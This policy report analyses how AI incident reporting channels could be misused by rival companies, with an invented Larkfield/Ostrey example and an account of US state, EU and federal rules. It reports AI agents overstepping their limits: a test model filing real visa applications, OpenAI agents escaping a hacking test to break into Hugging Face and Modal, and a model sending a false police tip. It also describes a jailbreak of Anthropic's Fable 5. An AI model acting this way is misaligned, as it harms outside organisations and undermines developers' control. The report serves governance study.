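# Designing AI incident reporting so that rivals cannot misuse it

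## What an AI incident report is and how a rival could misuse one

An AI incident report is a statement to a public authority that an AI model did, or nearly did, something dangerous. The company that develops or runs the model can file one, and in some places so can a user, a researcher or a competitor. Governments want these reports because checks before release miss some problems. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that language models can show unexpected abilities after release, and that audits beforehand may not prevent every incident. Nuclear power, civil aviation and medicine already have incident reporting systems.

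Competitors can also abuse a reporting channel like this. AI companies compete to release similar products, and an official inquiry into one company's model can be worth money to another. But a competitor may also be the first outsider to notice a real danger, because few other people have the skill and equipment to look for it. The channel's designers have to draw on competitors' knowledge while preventing them from using the authority to harm each other.

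Most of the evidence on how people misuse reporting channels comes from fields where these channels have existed for longer, such as drug regulation, stock markets and copyright. There is little evidence from AI itself. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted a requirement to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

### Incidents and near misses

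Researchers and officials have not settled on one definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A flaw that has not yet led to any event is a hazard. For example, a model's tendency to use any password it comes across is a hazard, and it becomes an incident only when the model uses one while working.

Three US agencies adopted a narrower definition in October 2026, in voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set,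 whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing the web or running programs.) The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The word "uninstructed" matters when a competitor provokes the incident. If someone hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A competitor who tricks a model into misbehaving has found a security weakness, which may well deserve a report, but has not shown that the model evades its controls unprompted. The public may not see the difference. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that the two kinds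 of event can produce similar headlines.

Near misses are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An authority that receives reports only when harm has occurred learns late and from few cases. But most AI reporting duties exclude near misses. For example, in the US state rules that LawAI, a legal research institute, examined, three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm.

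There is disagreement over whether the duty to report should cover near misses. Zaheed Kara, in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), recommends that it should, because developers may otherwise have no duty to report some serious failures. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), would have near misses shared voluntarily, and warns that broad definitions bring in so many reports that serious ones get overlooked. The Forum's members are large AI developers, who would have to do the reporting, but its concern is reasonable. Near misses are also easier for a hostile reporter to misuse than accidents, because there is no victim or damage to inspect and whether an event "could have" ended badly is a matter of judgement.

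### Self-reports and third-party reports

A self-report comes from the company that develops or runs the model. Hoefer describes one from October 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

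Only the company could have given a full account of that episode, because only it had the records of the model's actions and instructions. Companies are sometimes slow to share such records. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when a newspaper asked for comment. A writer for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says the incentive is perverse because the organisations best able to understand these failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

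A third-party report comes from anyone else: a user, a researcher, an employee acting alone, a company that an agent has broken into, or a competitor. According to Kara, recent incidents came to light through independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as the AI firms' own disclosures. CSET, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compares reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concludes that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fall short when used alone. A small example from aviation shows what a second source can add. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports of aircraft striking wildlife in the US regulator's database, and added details to another 7% that came from elsewhere.

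An interested reporter is a third party who gains, commercially or financially, if the company reported on is harmed. A direct competitor is nearly always an interested reporter. A bad-faith report is one that someone files because the process will harm its target, without caring whether the report is true. An interested reporter can file in good faith, and a bad-faith report can turn out to be true.

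### One report, from filing to enforcement

In this invented example, two companies, Larkfield and Ostrey, sell AI agents to businesses. Two weeks before Larkfield releases a new agent, engineers at Ostrey try a preview and find that when the agent lacks permission to open a file, it sometimes searches for a colleague's password and uses it. Ostrey reports Larkfield, although Ostrey's own agent does this about as often.

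At the filing stage, the authority needs only enough information to decide whether to look further. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that reporters label each report as initial, follow-up or final, and mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters can then file early and be honest about what they don't yet know. But easy filing also helps people who want to hide something. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered accounts of AI deception from public posts, had to guard against doctored screenshots and users who exaggerated or left out context.

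Ostrey's report is accurate, but it misleads by implying that only Larkfield has the fault. This selective reporting of shared faults may be the hardest misuse to catch, because every sentence in the report can be true. Such faults do recur across companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If the authority acts only on what Ostrey sent, customers may switch from Larkfield to Ostrey without being any safer.

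The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports into those to drop, those to watch and those to examine. Triage has no settled method, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists it among the choices California still faces in carrying out its AI law. A rival can exploit slow triage by filing a report shortly before a launch. If Ostrey does this, Larkfield has an open safety report against a product it is about to sell. Larkfield may then postpone the release without any official ordering it to, because going ahead would look reckless if the report proved right.

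An investigation costs the target much more than the reporter. The US guidance, as Hoefer summarises it, calls on companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write up the result. To do this, Larkfield must take engineers off the product and pay lawyers to read every answer before it goes out, while Ostrey has spent a few days running tests and filling in a form. In a price war, by contrast, the attacker loses money on its own sales for as long as the war lasts. Antitrust scholars noticed the attraction of using official process against a competitor long ago. Snyder and Kauper's *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* cites Richard Posner, Frank Easterbrook, William Baumol and Janusz Ordover for the argument that firms can use private antitrust suits to subvert competition, for example by suing to stop a rival's efficient merger.

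The answers themselves could also help Ostrey. They may describe how Larkfield trains its agent and which of its safeguards fail, and Ostrey would learn a good deal if the authority passed them on for comment or released them later. Fear of this can also discourage honest companies from reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving AI agents, warns that companies worried about exposing their intellectual property may report less.

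Publication lets other developers look for the same fault in their own models, which is a major reason to collect reports. The target can suffer damage well before any finding. Once people know that an authority is examining Larkfield's agent, Ostrey's sales staff can mention it to every customer the two companies share, and a clearance three months later will probably get less attention. Hoefer points out that a full account of what went wrong can also help plaintiffs and prosecutors.

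Aviation deals with part of this problem by removing names from reports. The US space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the confidential reporting system for American aviation and has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Removing names might not hide much in AI, because only a handful of companies build the leading models.

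Enforcement is the last stage. The authority may demand a fix, impose a fine or take a product off the market, though its powers vary with the law. In the EU, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act expressly requires authorities to take measures such as a recall only after serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, and leaves the response to incidents with general-purpose models to the European Commission's discretion. The most useful power for a rival is the interim measure, a temporary restriction that an authority imposes before it has finished investigating, when it has the least evidence. Larkfield could permanently lose customers if an authority held its release for a month, even if the authority then lifted the hold and found nothing wrong.

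### Dismissing a true report because of who sent it

Larkfield can easily reply that a competitor wrote the report two weeks before the launch. That is true, but it has no bearing on whether the agent steals passwords. Companies accused of real faults have a reason to change the subject. Wei and Heim cite research on US car safety investigations in which manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered the regulator in confusing language. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

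Officials can make the same mistake without prompting from the company. Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, told Congress that he worked out in four hours that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, then spent nearly a decade trying to get the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate, as The Washington Times (2009) reported. In 2005 he gave the agency a paper titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes one staff member as writing that "the author's motives are to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". The same person thought Markopolos lacked a detailed understanding of Madoff's operations.

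Suspicion of Markopolos's motives was only part of the SEC's failure. The agency's inspector general, H. David Kotz, found that staff had mishandled "detailed and credible complaints" for 16 years and had also bungled their own examinations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. But anyone could have checked Markopolos's reasoning without first deciding what he hoped to earn from it.

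### False alarms and missed dangers

An authority that receives reports can err by acting on a false report or by dropping a true one. Any filter strict enough to stop most false reports will also stop some true ones, and those will often come from outsiders.

If the authority demands internal logs before it opens a file, a developer reporting its own incident can provide them, but a user who watched an agent misbehave once cannot. Requiring names may deter people from reporting. Wei and Heim find that fear of being identified is a main reason why individuals stay silent, though they add that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make a follow-up investigation impossible. Penalties for false reports may also discourage a careful researcher who is 70% sure of a fault from reporting it.

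Barring competitors from filing reports would remove the most obvious source of bad faith, but it would also lose valuable reports. A competitor's engineers run the same sorts of test every day and know where to look, partly because their own models fail in the same places. Ordinary users are unlikely to replace those reports. In a European Commission poll on consumer products, which Wei and Heim cite, 81% of people who had a problem took it to the shop or service provider, and only 10% took it to a government agency.

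The harm done by accepting a false report or dismissing a true one depends on the stage. Opening a file on a false report wastes some of an official's time, while blocking a product because of one may do its maker lasting damage. Dismissing a true report about a dangerous model could be worse than either. A test that is sensible before a ban would therefore be far too strict when a report is filed.

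## The channels for reporting AI incidents in late 2026

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that create a channel for reporting AI incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and anyone may complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act. The US federal government has voluntary guidance and a task force working on a reporting process, and two bills are before Congress. None of the enacted laws requires anyone filing a report to disclose that they compete with the company they are reporting.

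### What counts as an incident in the three states

New York and Illinois copied much of the wording of California's *SB 53* (2025) into their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report an incident.

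All three laws use the term "critical safety incident" for any of these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

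A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

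In the invented example, Ostrey's report that Larkfield's agent uses colleagues' passwords would not meet this definition, because the agent has injured nobody and Ostrey has no evidence that it deceived Larkfield. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no real breakout by an AI agent had yet clearly met the states' threshold. According to GovAI, California officials said that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it.

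The high threshold lets officials quickly set aside weak accusations. But a competitor who has found a real fault may have to exaggerate it to meet the threshold.

### Who may report, and about whom

Each state's law requires an agency to set up a reporting channel for "a frontier developer or a member of the public". In California the agency is the Office of Emergency Services. In New York it is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026). In Illinois, under the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it is the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General.

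A report must include the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The laws do not require reporters to attach evidence, give their names or declare an interest, though an agency could ask for these on its form.

None of the three laws defines "member of the public" or excludes companies, so an engineer at Ostrey could report Larkfield. If Ostrey is itself a frontier developer, its report may get priority, because under all three laws officials "shall review" reports from frontier developers and "may review" reports from members of the public. The legislators were probably thinking of companies that report on their own models, but the clause isn't limited to those reports. Read literally, it requires officials to review a large competitor's accusation but not a university researcher's.

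Employees have a separate route in California and Illinois. Both states forbid retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if those staff have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. An employee who speaks up carelessly could lose that protection. The standard doesn't restrain competitors, who have no job at the target company to lose. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California doesn't extend protection against retaliation to the outside firms that evaluate models. These firms have the skill to find faults and often have less of a stake in the result than a competitor does.

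### Deadlines and secrecy

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

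These deadlines can start running long after the event. Hoefer recounts that a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

Members of the public have no deadline for reporting. Ostrey could find a fault in March and wait to report it until June, two weeks before Larkfield's launch. It could also pressure Larkfield by writing to it directly. If the letter gives a detailed account of an alleged incident, Larkfield's lawyers have to decide whether it is enough for a "reasonable belief", which would start the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois. A cautious company might report itself over a doubtful claim to avoid a fine for not reporting.

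All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so Ostrey cannot obtain Larkfield's own reports with a records request. This helps protect trade secrets and makes honest self-reports less risky. But the exemption covers only what an agency has to release, so Ostrey can still tell journalists or customers that it has reported Larkfield. Larkfield, meanwhile, may be unable to see the report it has to answer, because none of the laws requires an agency to show a developer an accusation or to let it reply.

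Officials may also pass reports on. California and Illinois let officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the office "may consider" those risks. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help smaller states learn about dangers, but it would also show unchecked accusations to many more officials.

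The public will see only anonymous totals. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### What a state report can lead to

The main threat to developers under these laws is a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. No state agency can use the laws to recall a model or halt its release because of an incident report. In California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers can be penalized for failing to report an incident, making certain false statements or breaking their own published safety frameworks. An accurate report from a competitor could therefore lead to penalties for a company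 that had failed to report the incident itself.

In Illinois the Attorney General may review public reports directly, while New York's office must consider forwarding reports to its attorney general. Competitors cannot sue under the incident laws themselves. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. LawAI finds it unclear what consequences California's reports will have. For now, a hostile reporter probably gains more from the publicity and the work the reported company must do to respond than from any penalty.

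New York could still tighten its channel before or after it opens. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments give the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Matias and Zhang want New York to adopt strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, and systems that make reporting less burdensome. The department could ask anyone who files a report whether they compete with the developer, and it could limit mandatory review to self-reports.

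Illinois has a conflict-of-interest rule for auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first state requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits examine whether developers follow their safety frameworks and publish what they should, but they do not check incident reports. The independence rule would still suit an investigator deciding whether Ostrey's accusation was true.

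### The EU's incident reports and complaints

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, generally within 15 days.

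Lawyers disagree about which events are serious enough to require a report. The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that this list arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach, although non-binding Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report that breach, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

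OpenAI reported the incident, but according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began investigating. The Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and restrict sales, so an EU report can have much heavier consequences than a state one.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or company, including a competitor, complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account. The complaint does not have to concern an incident, so Ostrey could complain about missing paperwork even if Larkfield's agent had never done anything dangerous.

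Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives downstream providers, companies that build an AI model into their own products, a right to complain about the developer of a general-purpose model. The Act's definition includes companies that build on their own models, so some of the developer's direct competitors may qualify. Complainants must describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why they think the developer broke them, a stricter requirement than anyone faces when reporting to a US state. This should discourage vague accusations, but a company with good lawyers can still write a detailed complaint about a minor problem.

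The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. As in the US states, this requirement does not stop complainants from publicising their own complaints.

### Washington's guidance, task force and bills

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Older rules may apply in some cases. Public companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

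In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how AI companies should notify the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November Hoefer said the government was still building this reporting system. Michael has to decide whether a company may report a competitor's incidents as well as its own. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. If companies could report each other's jailbreaks, Ostrey's staff could jailbreak Larkfield's models as often as they had time to and report each jailbreak as an incident.

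The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is harder to exploit in this way, because its definition of a control incident excludes misbehaviour caused by an attacker's commands. The guidance also sets up channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It advises developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Such logs could clear a company that a competitor has falsely accused, but officials cannot count on every developer having them because the guidance is voluntary.

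Two bills would create a legal duty to report AI incidents. One is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. According to his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the Department of Commerce would choose which models to cover, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would protect sensitive information and let developers file an early report and complete it later.

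Moran's list includes dangerous capabilities as well as events, such as a model's ability to enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Leading models tend to gain such abilities at about the same time, so a competitor could easily accuse one company of failing to report a capability that several share. With 48-hour notice, politicians would also receive some accounts when investigators had barely started. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reports Moran's view that a separate reporting bill has a better chance of passing than the broader AI bill then in draft.

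Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, using the reporting rules from that broader draft. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and members of the public could report them too. Loss of control, unauthorised access to a model's weights and deception of the developer would all be reportable even if nobody was harmed. An agent's escape from a test environment would probably qualify.

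The FRONTIER Act would also give a hostile reporter much more to gain. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days provisionally, and for 90 days under a final order, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A quick hearing, with the burden of proof on the government, would help protect the developer. But the reporting office would have no power to demand documents, so officials could struggle to check an accusation before deciding whether to act. The bill would replace the three states' incident reporting rules. Neither bill had become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

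### Reporting outside government

Anyone can also report an incident to the AI Incident Database, which has collected roughly 1,600 incidents since 2020. The database cannot make a company answer questions, and a public entry can damage a reputation without any official finding.

Reporters can also go straight to the developer. The three state laws require frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, but do not require an outsider to try this before going to the authorities. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. If competitors had to do the same for faults that posed no immediate danger, Ostrey would find it harder to surprise Larkfield just before a launch.

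### How GovAI's proposals would affect misuse

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules. It wants developers to report near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It also recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, officials would follow up, and the whole industry would learn from the failures.

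The near-miss proposal would create the most new opportunities for misuse, because Ostrey could then accuse Larkfield of hiding an event that harmed nobody. Extending reports to training and internal use carries less of this risk because competitors rarely see what happens inside another company, but it would give agencies more of each developer's secrets.

Tracing agents and preserving data would do the most to limit misuse. Merken and Scarcella mention incidents that outside researchers have only alleged to involve agents linked to OpenAI. Reliable tracing could show an authority whose agent was responsible, so that it didn't question the wrong company. Preserved records would let an innocent developer show what its model had done and make it harder for a guilty one to blame a malicious competitor.

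The effect of independent investigations depends on what triggers them. If an accusation alone were enough, Ostrey could impose months of work on Larkfield just by filing a form. If officials first had to find some support for the claim, an investigation would mostly hurt reporters who had made things up. GovAI criticizes the EU for not requiring independent outside investigations, which is a serious gap when the only detailed evidence comes from the accused company and its competitor.

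A safe harbour would weaken a competitor's threat to expose a fault, because the developer could report it first at less risk. It should cover only what companies report about themselves, since shielding accusations against others would remove one of the few reasons a competitor has to be careful. Sharing lessons across the industry would help with selective reports like Ostrey's, because every developer would have to look for the same fault. Officials would need to describe the fault without revealing how Larkfield builds its agent.

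### Rules on false and interested reports

The three state laws forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Ostrey would therefore not break this rule by misleading officials about Larkfield's agent, though Larkfield could. General laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply to a competitor who lies.

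New York and Illinois also make large frontier developers declare their main owners, and both will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Officials could use that list to spot a report from a competitor, but only if the reporter gives a name.

The EU comes closest to a rule on false reports. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who learn of a breach through their work, and the directive requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report false information. Articles 85 and 89 of the Act contain no equivalent penalty for a company that knowingly makes a false complaint about a competitor.

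| Channel and status | Who may report | Developer's deadline | Recipient | What a report can lead to | Rule on false or interested reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers and the public | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Only for developers' statements about themselves |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers and the public | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only for developers' statements about themselves |
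| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers and the public | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York, plus independence rules for auditors |
| EU incident reports on general-purpose models, in force | Developers | Without undue delay | AI Office | Information requests, evaluation, fines, market restrictions | Penalties for developers that give misleading answers to official requests |
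| EU complaints under Articles 85 and 89 | Anyone (85); downstream providers (89) | None | National authorities (85); AI Office (89) | Inquiries by the authority | Article 89 requires reasons; neither article penalises false complaints |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, voluntary | Developers | None binding | The three agencies | Shared lessons | No penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force, process in design | AI companies | Immediately | Federal officials | Undecided | Undecided |
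| AI Incident Reporting Act, bill | Developers | 7 days | Department of Commerce | Notice to Congress within 48 hours | Encourages good-faith reports |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Developers and the public | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Possible suspension of a model after a separate finding | Unclear |

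## Accusations and reports between AI companies, 2025 and 2026

AI companies reported or publicly accused one another several times in 2025 and 2026. No one has shown, in any of the best-known cases, that a company knowingly made a false report or made a report to hurt a competitor. The closest case to such misuse came in June 2026, when Anthropic was ordered to withdraw two models after Amazon told US officials about a weakness in one of them. The weakness was real but narrow, and other companies' models could produce the same results, but only Anthropic had to withdraw models. However, Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had a lot to lose from the order.

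### Hugging Face reports a break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where other developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and passwords. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. It told law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists, but it accused nobody because it didn't know whose model was responsible. It suggested that the agent might have used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

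Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI had been testing its own models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped from the test to look for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company went public the next day. Hugging Face had published its own account three days before the alert. One OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this access was.

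Hugging Face could prove from its own logs that an attack had happened, but it could trace the source only with OpenAI's logs. If a reporting form had required Hugging Face to name the company at fault, the company would have had to guess, and officials might have started by questioning the maker of an open-weight model.

OpenAI accepted responsibility but released details slowly. Executives at other AI companies pressed it to say more, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also used exposed passwords to enter a few accounts on other services. In August it named Modal, an AI cloud company where an agent had also broken into a customer's application.

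Outsiders checked much of this. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what the agents had done in both companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026), and the two firms investigated the incident together. Hugging Face had some reason to use the incident against OpenAI, since Euronews described it as a rival of OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

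California officials decided that the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, but in October the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. It asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents during a laboratory's internal tests. Even with a confession and outside investigators, officials had not settled within five months whether the law applied.

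### The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

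*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 during a routine test and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had an interest in making the warning sound incidental.

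At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has not confirmed that it discussed Anthropic with officials. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. But Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon's researchers.

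#### What the government had seen

In the Amazon report, researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Commerce letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

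The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Most of what outsiders know about the report therefore comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed it. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose who saw the report.

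The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. According to Business Recorder, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

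#### Whether the danger was real

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic accepted the finding and trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic says the jailbreak reached only the safeguards' "safety margin", meaning requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

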